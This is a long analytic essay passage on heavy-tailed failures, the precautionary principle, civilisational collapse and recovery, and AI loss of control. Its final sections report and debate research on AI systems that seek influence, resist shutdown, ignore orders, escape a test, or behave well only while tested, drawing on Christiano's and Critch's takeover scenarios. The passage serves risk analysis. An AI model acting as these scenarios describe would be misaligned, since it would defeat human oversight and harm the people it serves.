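The forest therefore stays near the density at which trees just connect. The same kind of lightning strike can burn a single tree or most of the forest. Fire sizes follow a power law with α of about 0.2, a very heavy tail, up to the size of the grid.

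Something similar could happen wherever quiet periods encourage people to use up slack. A power company that has had no blackouts for years may run its lines closer to their limits, until a large blackout forces it to invest. R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, would then keep returning to about 1. This is plausible, but a power law in blackout data would not confirm it, because other mechanisms can also produce one.

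Carlson and Doyle showed in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that design can also produce heavy tails, when engineers make a system as efficient as possible given known hazards. In their forest-fire model, a forester plants trees in blocks separated by firebreaks. Firebreaks take up space, so the forester makes the blocks small where fires are common and large where they are rare. Most fires are then small, and the few large ones happen where the forester expected hardly any.

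An invented example shows the drawback of this efficiency. Suppose that each half of a forest has 10,000 trees and that the forester can divide the forest into at most 110 blocks. Lightning starts 100 fires a century, 99 in the east, and each burns one block, which then grows back. The plan that loses the fewest trees has about 100 blocks of 100 trees in the east and 10 blocks of 1,000 in the west.

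| Plan | Trees lost per century, as expected | Trees lost if 99 of the fires are in the west |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised blocks | 10,900 | 99,100 |
| Equal blocks | 18,200 | 18,200 |

The optimised forest does better than the equal one as long as the forecast is right, but more than five times worse if the climate changes and lightning strikes elsewhere. Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as robust to the uncertainties designers planned for but hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) compares them to complex organisms, which may survive large changes in their environment but die when a microbe damages the mechanism that keeps them stable. The Spanish grid's automatic schemes for cutting off customers, which were built for a different kind of emergency, had a similar weakness in 2025.

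The theory has a gap as an explanation of power laws. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle get a power law for the sizes of failures only by assuming other power laws at the start. But the fragility doesn't depend on power laws. The forest in the example has only two block sizes, so it has no power law, and it still fails badly when the forecast is wrong.

The two mechanisms need different remedies. A system that drifts towards a critical point needs someone to keep restoring its slack, especially in quiet years. An optimised system needs some protection against hazards its designers consider unlikely, even though this makes it less efficient in normal conditions.

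### Blackouts, data breaches and nuclear accidents

Blackouts are among the better-documented failures of large technical systems. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) analyses 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, the largest of which affected 7.5 million customers. It fits a power law to the 59 that affected more than about 230,000 customers and finds an exponent, α, of 1.3 ± 0.3.

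That margin of error greatly changes the estimated share of these large blackouts that would reach 50 million customers. The fit gives about 1 in 220 if α is 1.0 and about 1 in 5,500 if α is 1.6. The mean would also be infinite at 1.0 but finite at 1.6.

Sornette reports an analysis of identity theft based on a public database of data breaches up to December 2007. Among breaches with more than 70,000 victims, the exponent α was about 0.7, and it stayed roughly the same as the database grew. An exponent that low implies an infinite mean, but a breach can't have more victims than there are people. The average large breach would have about 2.7 million victims if the limit were 300 million, and about 7.5 million if it were 8 billion. The median would be about 190,000 in either case. The average therefore depends mostly on how large a breach could be, which can't be determined from past breaches.

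Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for researchers to estimate the tail exponent α precisely. The standard error is at least roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail, or about a third of α for ten accidents. The estimate would also depend on how researchers measured accident size. Three Mile Island would be very large if measured by reactor damage but small if measured by injuries.

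These figures do not apply directly to AI, because a database breach and a failure of many AI agents would spread in different ways and stop for different reasons. Researchers would need records of AI failures and their sizes, and would have to check whether the pattern held as the systems changed.

### How strong is the evidence for power laws?

Researchers used to identify power laws by plotting data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Clauset and colleagues showed that this is unreliable, because other distributions can look straight too. Their method first estimates the exponent α and the size at which the power law begins. It then generates artificial data from the fitted power law and checks whether the real data fit about as well. Finally, it compares the power law with other distributions.

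"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seven clearly did not. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was truly convincing in only one case, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The tests ruled out a log-normal distribution for only one of the 24. Log-normal distributions arise when many random factors multiply together, and they always have a finite mean and variance.

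For most purposes here, the choice between a power law and a log-normal matters less than it may seem, because a log-normal can also have a heavy tail. Taleb says his argument would be the same without power laws but would take longer to state. He is right that people would still have reason to distrust a record without extreme events. But as Clauset and colleagues point out, the choice of distribution greatly affects estimates of the very largest events, even when the candidates fit the existing data equally well.

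A power law fitted the blackout data better than an exponential did, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Newman had earlier left blackouts out of his list of power laws because he thought the evidence was too thin. Blackout sizes may well have a heavy tail, but these data don't establish it.

Physical limits are another reason for caution. A fire can't be larger than its forest, and the Iberian blackout stopped near the French border. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a cut-off fitted both wildfires and earthquakes much better than one without. With a cut-off, the mean and variance are always finite, and the worst case may be much milder than under a pure power law.

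How reassuring a limit on the size of failures is depends on where the limit lies. If a failure can't spread beyond one country's grid, the rest of the world is protected, but a flaw in an AI model used by millions of organisations may have no comparable limit. Anyone claiming that AI failures are heavy-tailed therefore needs to explain what would stop the largest one. Whether such a failure could cause extinction is a separate question, because even one that reached everywhere might be temporary.

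### The precautionary argument

When the largest failures are so hard to estimate, one response is to avoid some risks altogether. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for a version of this response when an action could cause ruin, which means total and irreversible harm. They would require anyone who wants to take an action suspected of posing such a threat to show with near certainty that it is safe.

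Their first argument is that small risks add up with repetition, as they do across the FAA's many routers, and that a gambler who loses everything can't keep betting. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin will probably cause it if people repeat the action 10,000 times, even though each decision may look reasonable.

The second argument concerns the size of the harm, which they measure by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, outweighs every finite benefit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

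They also argue that doubt about scientific models is a reason for more caution. A less certain forecast has a wider range of outcomes, which makes the worst ones more likely.

Taleb and colleagues acknowledge critics' concern that the precautionary principle could block reasonable risks, so they restrict it to risks that combine heavy tails with effects on the whole system. They think it doesn't cover small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident would do local damage that people can study and weigh. They think it does cover genetically modified crops, because the crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond control, and because farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas.

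This answer works only if people can sort risks correctly, and genetically modified crops show how hard that is. Taleb and colleagues infer a heavy tail mainly from how scientists make the crops, which bypasses the slow natural selection that traditional varieties went through. They don't measure it from the sizes of past harms. They would reply that evidence of ruin always comes too late. But someone who opposed a vaccine or a new source of energy could say the same, so the principle needs a way to separate serious suspicions from weak ones.

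Treating ruin as an infinite loss, so that any chance of it outweighs every benefit, would also rule out many precautions, because banning a technology might have some tiny chance of leaving humanity unable to stop a pandemic or an asteroid. When both choices carry some risk of ruin, people have to compare the probabilities. The loss may also be finite, because humanity is unlikely to last forever even if it avoids every accident. An enormous finite loss would still justify a great deal of caution, but a one-in-a-trillion risk would no longer count the same as a one-in-ten risk.

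The argument from repetition is better, but it assumes that the chance of ruin doesn't shrink. If that chance started at 1 in 10,000 and people learned enough to halve it each time, the total risk would never exceed about 2 in 10,000. A developer that releases many AI models could answer the argument by showing that each release makes the next one safer, but a run of releases without a catastrophe would not be enough to show this.

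Taleb and colleagues reject the claim that a technology is safe because it has not caused ruin yet. This is in tension with their trust in nature, which rests partly on life having survived billions of years of natural variation. If life had died out, nobody would be here to observe it, so survival alone is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The most useful part of their case may be the distinction between local and global harm, which doesn't depend on harm being infinite or on knowing α precisely. They would allow nuclear energy in quantities small enough for any accident to stay local. Governments could treat AI similarly, letting hospitals and power companies experiment freely with different systems but demanding much stronger evidence of safety before most of these institutions depend on the same one. This would limit the worst failure only to the extent that the systems did not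 share flaws.

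## Could civilisation fail to recover?

Whether a large enough failure could be beyond recovery depends on what survivors would have left and what they could do with it. (People could also permanently lose control of their future without any collapse, which is a separate problem.)

Researchers use "collapse" in several senses. Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023) gives the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition, a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. University College Cork's *What is societal collapse?* defines it as the loss of a society's collective ability to meet most people's basic needs. Luisa Rodriguez, in a study of whether collapse could lead to extinction, uses a stricter definition, in which almost all of the world's industrial farming, power, water, transport, communications and effective government stop working at the same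 time for more than six months. The fall of the Western Roman Empire fits Tainter's definition, but no event in history fits Rodriguez's, so past collapses are only indirect evidence about a global one.

### From a vulnerable world to a fragile one

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball, such as an easy way to build a nuclear bomb at home, would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing great harm or solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they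 could.

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because harmless inventions can pile up until the pile gives way. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, the world's systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough for complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim makes three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

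1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communications or transport, new technology keeps adding efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that resilience becomes cheap.
3. Fragility remains hard to find, so some failures come as a surprise.

The first assumption is fairly modest, since one critical system is enough to satisfy it, but there are exceptions to the trend. Manheim notes that fault-tolerant computing, which spreads work over many machines, arguably improves both efficiency and resilience. The second assumption depends on competition. If AI made goods much cheaper, countries could afford a lot of spare equipment, but rival firms might spend the savings competing with one another. AI could undermine the third assumption by finding weak points before they fail, or strengthen it by filling systems with code that nobody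 has read.

Like Perrow's claim of inevitability, the hypothesis needs a timescale, because even a small constant risk adds up over time. Manheim makes the stronger claim that the risk itself rises, but does not estimate how fast.

Fragile systems would not be enough for a collapse. Manheim adds three preconditions:

1. People cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones.
2. Failures are rare enough for complexity to grow far beyond what people could maintain or replace.
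3. Failures spread from one system to another, or coincide because the systems share a single point of failure.

### Is there a simpler fallback?

Manheim's main example is farming. A traditional family farm depended on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals. Losing any of these could eventually end the farm, but different farms rarely had the same trouble at the same time, and a farmer could borrow from the neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that analyse its data. If the servers go down, a maize farm may be unable to run its irrigation, and a dairy farm may lose track of its supplies and be unable to feed its cows.

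Going back to older methods is hard because farms discard old equipment, and old techniques disappear when the workers who know them leave. Older software is also hard to return to, because old operating systems often won't run on new hardware, and manufacturers have scrapped the production lines for the old hardware.

In an earlier paper, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), Manheim imagines a communications network that nobody can restart. One piece of software sends data and another sets up the routes. Each now needs the other to be running, although neither did when engineers first built the network. Engineers could send the older software to every site by post, but only if the postal service didn't depend on the same network. Spain had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when failed voice communications slowed the restart of its grid.

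This precondition is weak because a fallback doesn't have to be as good as the system it replaces. It is plausible that no simpler system could feed everyone alive today, but much less plausible that none could feed anyone. A farm without computer-controlled irrigation may still produce some food. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or perhaps 3 billion people through advanced subsistence farming and a mostly vegetarian diet. A permanent return to simpler methods could therefore kill more than 5 billion people without causing extinction.

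### Can moderate spending on safety make things worse?

Manheim uses the second precondition to argue that preventing small failures can lead to a larger one. Small failures prompt people to look for weaknesses and pay to fix them. If a firm spends enough to prevent most small failures, but not enough to remove the underlying fragility, its systems can keep growing more complex and interconnected, which makes the eventual failure larger. The 2018 paper calls this build-up a "complexity overhang".

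Making failures rarer can increase the total damage, as an invented example shows. A system gains one new dependency each year, and engineers remove all the added dependencies after every failure. With a failure every two years, each involves two dependencies. If better maintenance reduces this to one failure every 20 years, that failure involves 20. If damage is proportional to the number of dependencies, the ten smaller failures do as much damage in total as the single large one. But if damage grows with the square of that number, because the dependencies interact, the total over 20 years rises from 40 to 400.

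Manheim expects firms to stop at moderate spending because they bear only part of the cost of their own failure. Suppose a firm's failure would cost it £1 billion and everyone else another £10 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth £10 million to the firm and £110 million to society as a whole. If the measure costs £50 million, the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

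The economic argument is sound, and regulation or liability could partly correct the problem. The complexity overhang is more doubtful. It assumes that people simplify their systems mainly after failures, but they can also learn from near misses and drills. Large failures also don't seem especially rare at present. Manheim concedes that complexity is fairly unlikely to build up far enough if failures are unrelated, because some system will fail first. But frequent failures help only if people act on them, and the FAA's 2009 outage did not prevent the one in 2026.

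*How long until recovery after collapse?*, a research review, reports that societies with more frequent population declines tended to recover from them faster. Modern civilisation has little experience of such recoveries, so it might recover more slowly. But this is a correlation among early societies, and what they learned from repeated famines may have little to do with how companies respond to software faults.

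### Hidden shared suppliers

For the third precondition, Manheim points to the car industry. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. Later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back.

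Firms can share a weakness without sharing a supplier. Processors of different designs were vulnerable to Spectre, a family of security flaws, because they used the same general technique for predicting which instructions would come next.

The shortage of metallic paint is good evidence that failures can coincide in ways companies don't expect, but weak evidence about collapse, because carmakers could still make cars in other colours. A better test would trace the suppliers of food, water, power and medicine in many countries and count those that have no substitute.

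### From collapse to extinction

Manheim doubts that collapse alone would cause extinction. Even if food supplies failed almost completely, some self-sufficient group would probably survive with enough genetic diversity to continue. The 2018 paper describes how a gradual collapse could threaten such groups. Hungry people would look for the remaining supplies, and the groups would find it hard to hide in a highly connected world. Fighting over the supplies could destroy much of them.

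Rodriguez expects violence too, but thinks most of it would end once the available supplies could support the people who were left. Another difficulty for Manheim's argument is that people who seize a group's food survive, at least for a while. For humanity to go extinct, they would have to destroy the means of producing more food, such as seeds, animals and skills, everywhere people could live.

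Rodriguez considers three catastrophes that could lead to collapse and estimates how likely each is to cause extinction within about a generation. The last row of the table gives the point at which this estimate passes 50 per cent.

| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Example | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Pandemic, with infrastructure intact | Exceedingly unlikely |
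| 90% | 800 million | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Worse nuclear winter plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None given | Passes 50 per cent |

One reason for this optimism is that between 1 and 2 billion people are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. Others would have time to learn. Leftover goods might last billions of people only several months to a year, but could last a much smaller population for up to a decade. A population may need only 100 to 1,000 people to remain viable.

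Learning to live off the land can be harder than it sounds. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the Inuit who lived there. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse could learn from neighbours and books. Rodriguez found that a popular survival guide covered most of the skills such explorers lacked.

Dispersal matters even more than skill. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.99 to the power of 800). But this assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of something that no group could survive, such as a disease that reached them all, the total risk would be about thirty times as high. As with backup equipment,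 adding more groups would not reduce that part of the risk.

There is little research behind these judgements. Rodriguez spent five to ten hours on whether people could survive without key systems, and one or two on conflict. Few others have done more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries may not exist. It is still much more certain that extinction requires almost everyone to die than that any of the numerical estimates are right.

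### Would survivors rebuild?

Humanity could survive and still never regain an advanced civilisation. In an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considers a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so it would probably begin again. The industrial revolution happened only once, which may mean that it needed a rare combination of conditions, or that it spread too fast for other regions to start their own. Rodriguez's best guess is that people starting from nothing would take about 10,000 years to get from farming to industry, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years.

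Survivors would have a large head start, since they could salvage tools and copy existing machines. Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions, where books last longest, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Fuel would be harder to reach than it was the first time, but a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Rodriguez estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

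From these times, Rodriguez calculates a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery, using an estimate that natural hazards have a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. This figure is the chance of surviving long enough to recover. It assumes that people would rebuild if they had the time, and it leaves out later wars and other human-caused disasters.

People can also lose a skill while examples of it are all around them. Inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Builders largely lost the Roman technique for making concrete for well over a thousand years, although the Pantheon was still standing. Books should make such losses less likely, but they are a poor way to learn practical skills such as surgery. In a note added later, Rodriguez says that permanent stagnation now seems somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global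 warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

### What past collapses can tell us

The historical record is mildly encouraging. *How long until recovery after collapse?* reports that most past population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse. The collapses described in *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, from Mesopotamia to the Songhai Empire in West Africa, were local, though the effects of Rome's fall lasted for centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that people would probably rebuild after a global collapse, because separate peoples have founded civilisations independently several times. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, but attributes most of it to AI that does not share human goals.

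Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers extinction after a collapse and permanent collapse unlikely, but doesn't rule out either. Belfield thinks the political and ethical systems that would dominate a rebuilt world matter more. A civilisation could regain its technology under a government that made the future much worse.

One reply is that earlier societies could draw on places that were still functioning. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, but it had the rest of Japan to help it. *From Regions to the World* argues that severe crises used to be local, even when several happened at once, but that the modern world has global ones.

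Past societies also depended less on systems they could not run by hand. When the Roman empire fell, a farmer lost roads, markets and protection, but could still plough a field. Residents of a modern city can't pump water through its pipes themselves when the power fails.

This reply is convincing about how many people would die and how long recovery might take. It is less convincing as an argument that the collapse would be permanent, because more than a billion people still farm largely for themselves. If that number keeps falling, or if those farmers come to depend on industrial seed and fertiliser, the world will lose some of its best protection against a permanent collapse.

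### A separate argument for each step

Because people can survive and recover from so much, evidence of a severe disaster is not evidence of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break a typical path from an AI failure to an existential catastrophe into stages:

1. A hazardous process involving AI begins.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
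4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. People fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. The loss is permanent.

Each transition needs its own argument because different things could prevent each one. Limits on what an AI system can do might prevent serious effects. Spare equipment might stop the effects from spreading, and food stores and scattered populations might keep a catastrophe from becoming permanent. A study of cascades in power grids can provide evidence for the third stage but almost none for the last two.

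Someone who predicts extinction has to explain how the last survivors die, including those who never depended on the failed systems, while a prediction of permanent collapse requires an explanation of why survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a long delay isn't enough to show that a collapse is permanent, because a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later.

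Splitting the path this way can make the risk look too small. If each of the six transitions has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole path has only a 1 in 64 chance. But there may be many paths, and some could skip stages. Several safeguards could also fail together because they rely on the same communications or institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, so their framework is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for measuring the risk.

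An observation by Sienicki and Sienicki helps to test Manheim's claim about moderate spending. Prevention that mostly removes recoverable catastrophes can lower the overall risk while leaving a higher proportion of unrecoverable ones. If better safety reduced the chance of a global catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, and the share beyond recovery rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe would still fall, from 0.1 to 0.06 per cent. In this example, moderate spending would increase that chance only if the share rose above 5 per cent. A larger eventual failure is therefore not enough to make the spending a mistake.

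### Six months without automated power and freight

A hypothetical future scenario shows the limits of the evidence. Most of the world's grid operators and freight companies use control software built on the same AI model, and a hidden flaw appears everywhere at once. Power grids shut down, and ports, warehouses and lorries lose the systems that direct their freight.

The CrowdStrike update of 2024 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 are smaller precedents for the start of this scenario. The scenario also assumes heavy reliance on one model, which is a plausible guess about the future.

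In the first days, operators would try to restart the grids by hand. Spain restored power in less than 16 hours, with help from France and Morocco. If every neighbour had also lost power, operators would have to begin with the few power stations that can start without outside power. Lost skills and failed communications would slow them down. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to organise them. It is reasonable to extrapolate from cases like Spain's that a restart could take weeks in some countries.

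There is no precedent for a worldwide outage lasting months. Parts of Puerto Rico were without grid power for most of a year after Hurricane Maria in 2017, but the storm had wrecked the lines, and food, fuel and repair crews came from outside. In this scenario, faulty software causes the outage, and the lines and power stations are intact. Engineers would disconnect the software and try to run at least part of the grid without it. They might fail if utilities had scrapped the manual controls and no longer employed anyone who could use them. There is no evidence that this is true across the world today, and the rest of the scenario is conjecture.

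If the outage did continue, cities would run short of food long before the world's stocks were gone, because much of the remaining food would be elsewhere. Water treatment would stop as backup fuel ran out. Hunger, disease and violence might kill hundreds of millions of people, or even billions. If farming, communications and government also failed for more than six months, this would count as a collapse by Rodriguez's definition.

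Even then, the scenario includes no radiation, sudden climate change or engineered disease. Many subsistence farmers would still have land, seeds and the knowledge to use them. Other survivors would have working power stations, vehicles and libraries, and some of the people who used to run them would still be alive. A nuclear war during the chaos could destroy much of this, but Rodriguez thinks humanity would probably survive that too. The collapse would be permanent only if something kept people from rebuilding for generations, everywhere they tried.

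## Accidents, misaligned goals and loss of control

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Unlike a broken power grid, an AI system might resist engineers who try to restart it, if a restart would interfere with its goal. Such a system could keep survivors from recovering after a collapse, or it could end human control without a collapse.

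An event can be both an accident and a result of misalignment. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026, for example, was an accident for the company whether the agents were blundering or competently pursuing a goal. The difference matters because a system that blunders will probably do something else on the next attempt and has no reason to defend its mistake, while a system with the wrong goal may keep pursuing it and get better at it as it becomes more capable.

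### Measuring how AI models fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave AI models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. The share of error that comes from variance is what they call incoherence:

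incoherence = variance / error

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. The table gives figures for three invented models answering a question with four options. The figures are based on squared distances, one of the three measures in the paper.

| Answers over many attempts | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
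| Each option equally often | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise each wrong option equally often | 10% | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

The last of the three models is both the most reliable and the most incoherent, because incoherence describes the mix of errors a model makes, not how many it makes.

The main models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software projects, and responded to questions meant to reveal dangerous tendencies, such as a wish to avoid being disconnected.

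The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues tested whether difficulty alone explained this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although about as accurate, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. Length may still be a symptom rather than a cause, since a confused model may go on for longer.

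Instructing models to reason for longer had a different effect. It improved their accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed about the same or rose a little. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also reports a survey in which people judged the more intelligent animals, organisations and AI models to be less coherent, though the survey measured impressions, not behaviour.

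Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If bias and variance contribute equally to a model's error, averaging ten answers cuts incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50 to about 9 per cent. Averaging is much less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent often can't undo an action and try again.

Whether errors come from bias or variance also affects the size of a failure. Copies of a model share its bias, so errors from bias can affect many users at once. Errors from variance are more likely to differ in timing and form, which makes a global failure less likely unless one of them starts a cascade.

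### Would more capable AI fail by accident?

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the system was not trained to pursue. In their example, an AI system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant starts reading French poetry instead, and the reactor melts down.

Developers can reward the wrong thing during training, and a capable model may then pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues think researchers should pay relatively more attention to this problem. They believe their own tasks were largely free of it, so the experiments are a poor guide to how common it is.

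Critics objected that the share of error due to variance can be misleading. Even if variance caused 99.9 per cent of a very powerful system's error, the rest could include a consistent attempt to gain power. One of the researchers replied that this would still be a better position, because the system's unintended goals would vary between copies and over time. That seems right for two systems with the same total error, but a consistent error can do more harm than its share suggests because each step can build on the last.

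Critics also thought the paper overstated its findings about model size. In tests of Google's Gemma 3 models, larger models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest group. Hägele and colleagues later revised their summary of the study, and the revised version describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

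The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its data. It points out that almost none of the possible systems that change step by step act as optimisers of a fixed goal, but almost none write grammatical English either, and developers routinely train models that do. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said the point was that every such property takes work to produce. AI companies are working hard on models that can complete long tasks, though this may reduce errors without changing the mix of errors.

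The method works only on tasks with a known right answer, so it can't measure open-ended or hidden goals. A model that behaved well in tests in order to pursue some other aim later would make few errors to analyse. Varied behaviour can also serve a goal well, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably. This would matter for a system that negotiates or competes, though hardly for exam questions.

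The researchers ran the tests in summer 2025, and companies have since released far more capable models. The link between longer tasks and more varied errors is the finding most likely to hold for these newer models, since it appeared across all the tasks and leading models in the study. Researchers could usefully repeat failed tasks with the relevant safety instruction restated just before the harmful action. If the model then behaved well, it had probably lost track of the instruction, but if it still did harm, its goals would be a more likely explanation.

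### When an accident leaves AI in control

Random errors would leave people free to repair the damage. In a scenario that Christiano published in 2019, people can't do so, because some of the AI systems involved also seek influence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers search through a huge number of possible AI behaviours and keep those that score well in training. A system that sought influence would score well too, because doing its job well would be a good way to gain influence.
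2. People come to rely on AI in companies, law enforcement and armies. Occasionally a system fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears, and people learn to prevent that kind of failure.
3. Reliance grows until society could not recover if many automated systems failed together.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and they fail. Their failures create unfamiliar conditions for others, which fail in turn.
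5. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what is left than from cooperating. People can no longer get rid of them.

Christiano noted that the breakdown might at first be hard to distinguish from any other failure of a complex system. People lose control because of the accident, and the systems' goals then keep them from regaining it. Preventing small failures could make things worse by removing the medium-sized ones that might have prompted a serious response. Manheim has a similar worry about moderate spending on safety.

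The same result could come without a visible breakdown. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Christiano also described a slower path, in which AI becomes extremely good at improving whatever people can easily measure. Official figures for wealth and crime would keep improving while reflecting people's lives less and less, and human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over society's direction. Christiano's median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

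An early objection was that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. By analogy, society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

Defenders of the scenario replied that a system might still gain from a crisis if it expected people to take back its influence later, or to hand it more power in an emergency. They added that the systems would not need a shared plan, just as many military commanders in China's warlord era seized power for themselves without any elaborate agreement. One objector answered that much depends on how powerful each system is. Enough of them would find it hard to combine against the rest if each were about as powerful as a company, but could do so fairly easily if each were as powerful as a country.

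This objection applies only to deliberate action. Systems that share a weakness can fail together in unfamiliar conditions, even if the failure harms them all. But without influence-seeking, such a failure would be much like the six-month outage of power and freight, terrible but probably not permanent. The scenario also leaves out the details that matter most here: whether AI systems would need control of armies or basic infrastructure to make recovery impossible, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one at a time.

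### The production web

Christiano's sudden scenario depends on what particular AI systems are trying to do. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that competition could end human control regardless of who carries out each step. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) compares this competitive process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will soon rejoin the others, so the group still arrives.

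Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI software that manages staff and finds profitable deals, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can make almost anything without outside help. They sell people cheap, plentiful goods and pay generous settlements to the workers they replace, so it is hard to prove harm in court. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need but machines don't.

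Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever produces faster. On this view, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little because another company would take its place.

In a second story, which connects this idea to accidents, two countries build systems to detect an attack and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, people monitor the screens, but they have orders to retaliate, so the result is the same. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would reduce the danger, but the policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause and would remain dangerous however good the detectors were.

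Christiano replied to the production web scenario that an aligned company could automate just as fully, trade just as quickly and still hand the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, the owners' AI systems would work to secure supplies. The scenario therefore seems to depend on ordinary misalignment in the companies' AI.

Looking after people might also cost too little to put a company out of business. Suppose that most investors reinvest 99 per cent of their returns, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If both earn the same rate of return, then by the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the group's has grown about 6,900-fold. Its share of the world's wealth falls by less than a third over an enormous period of growth. (Christiano used a similar example.)

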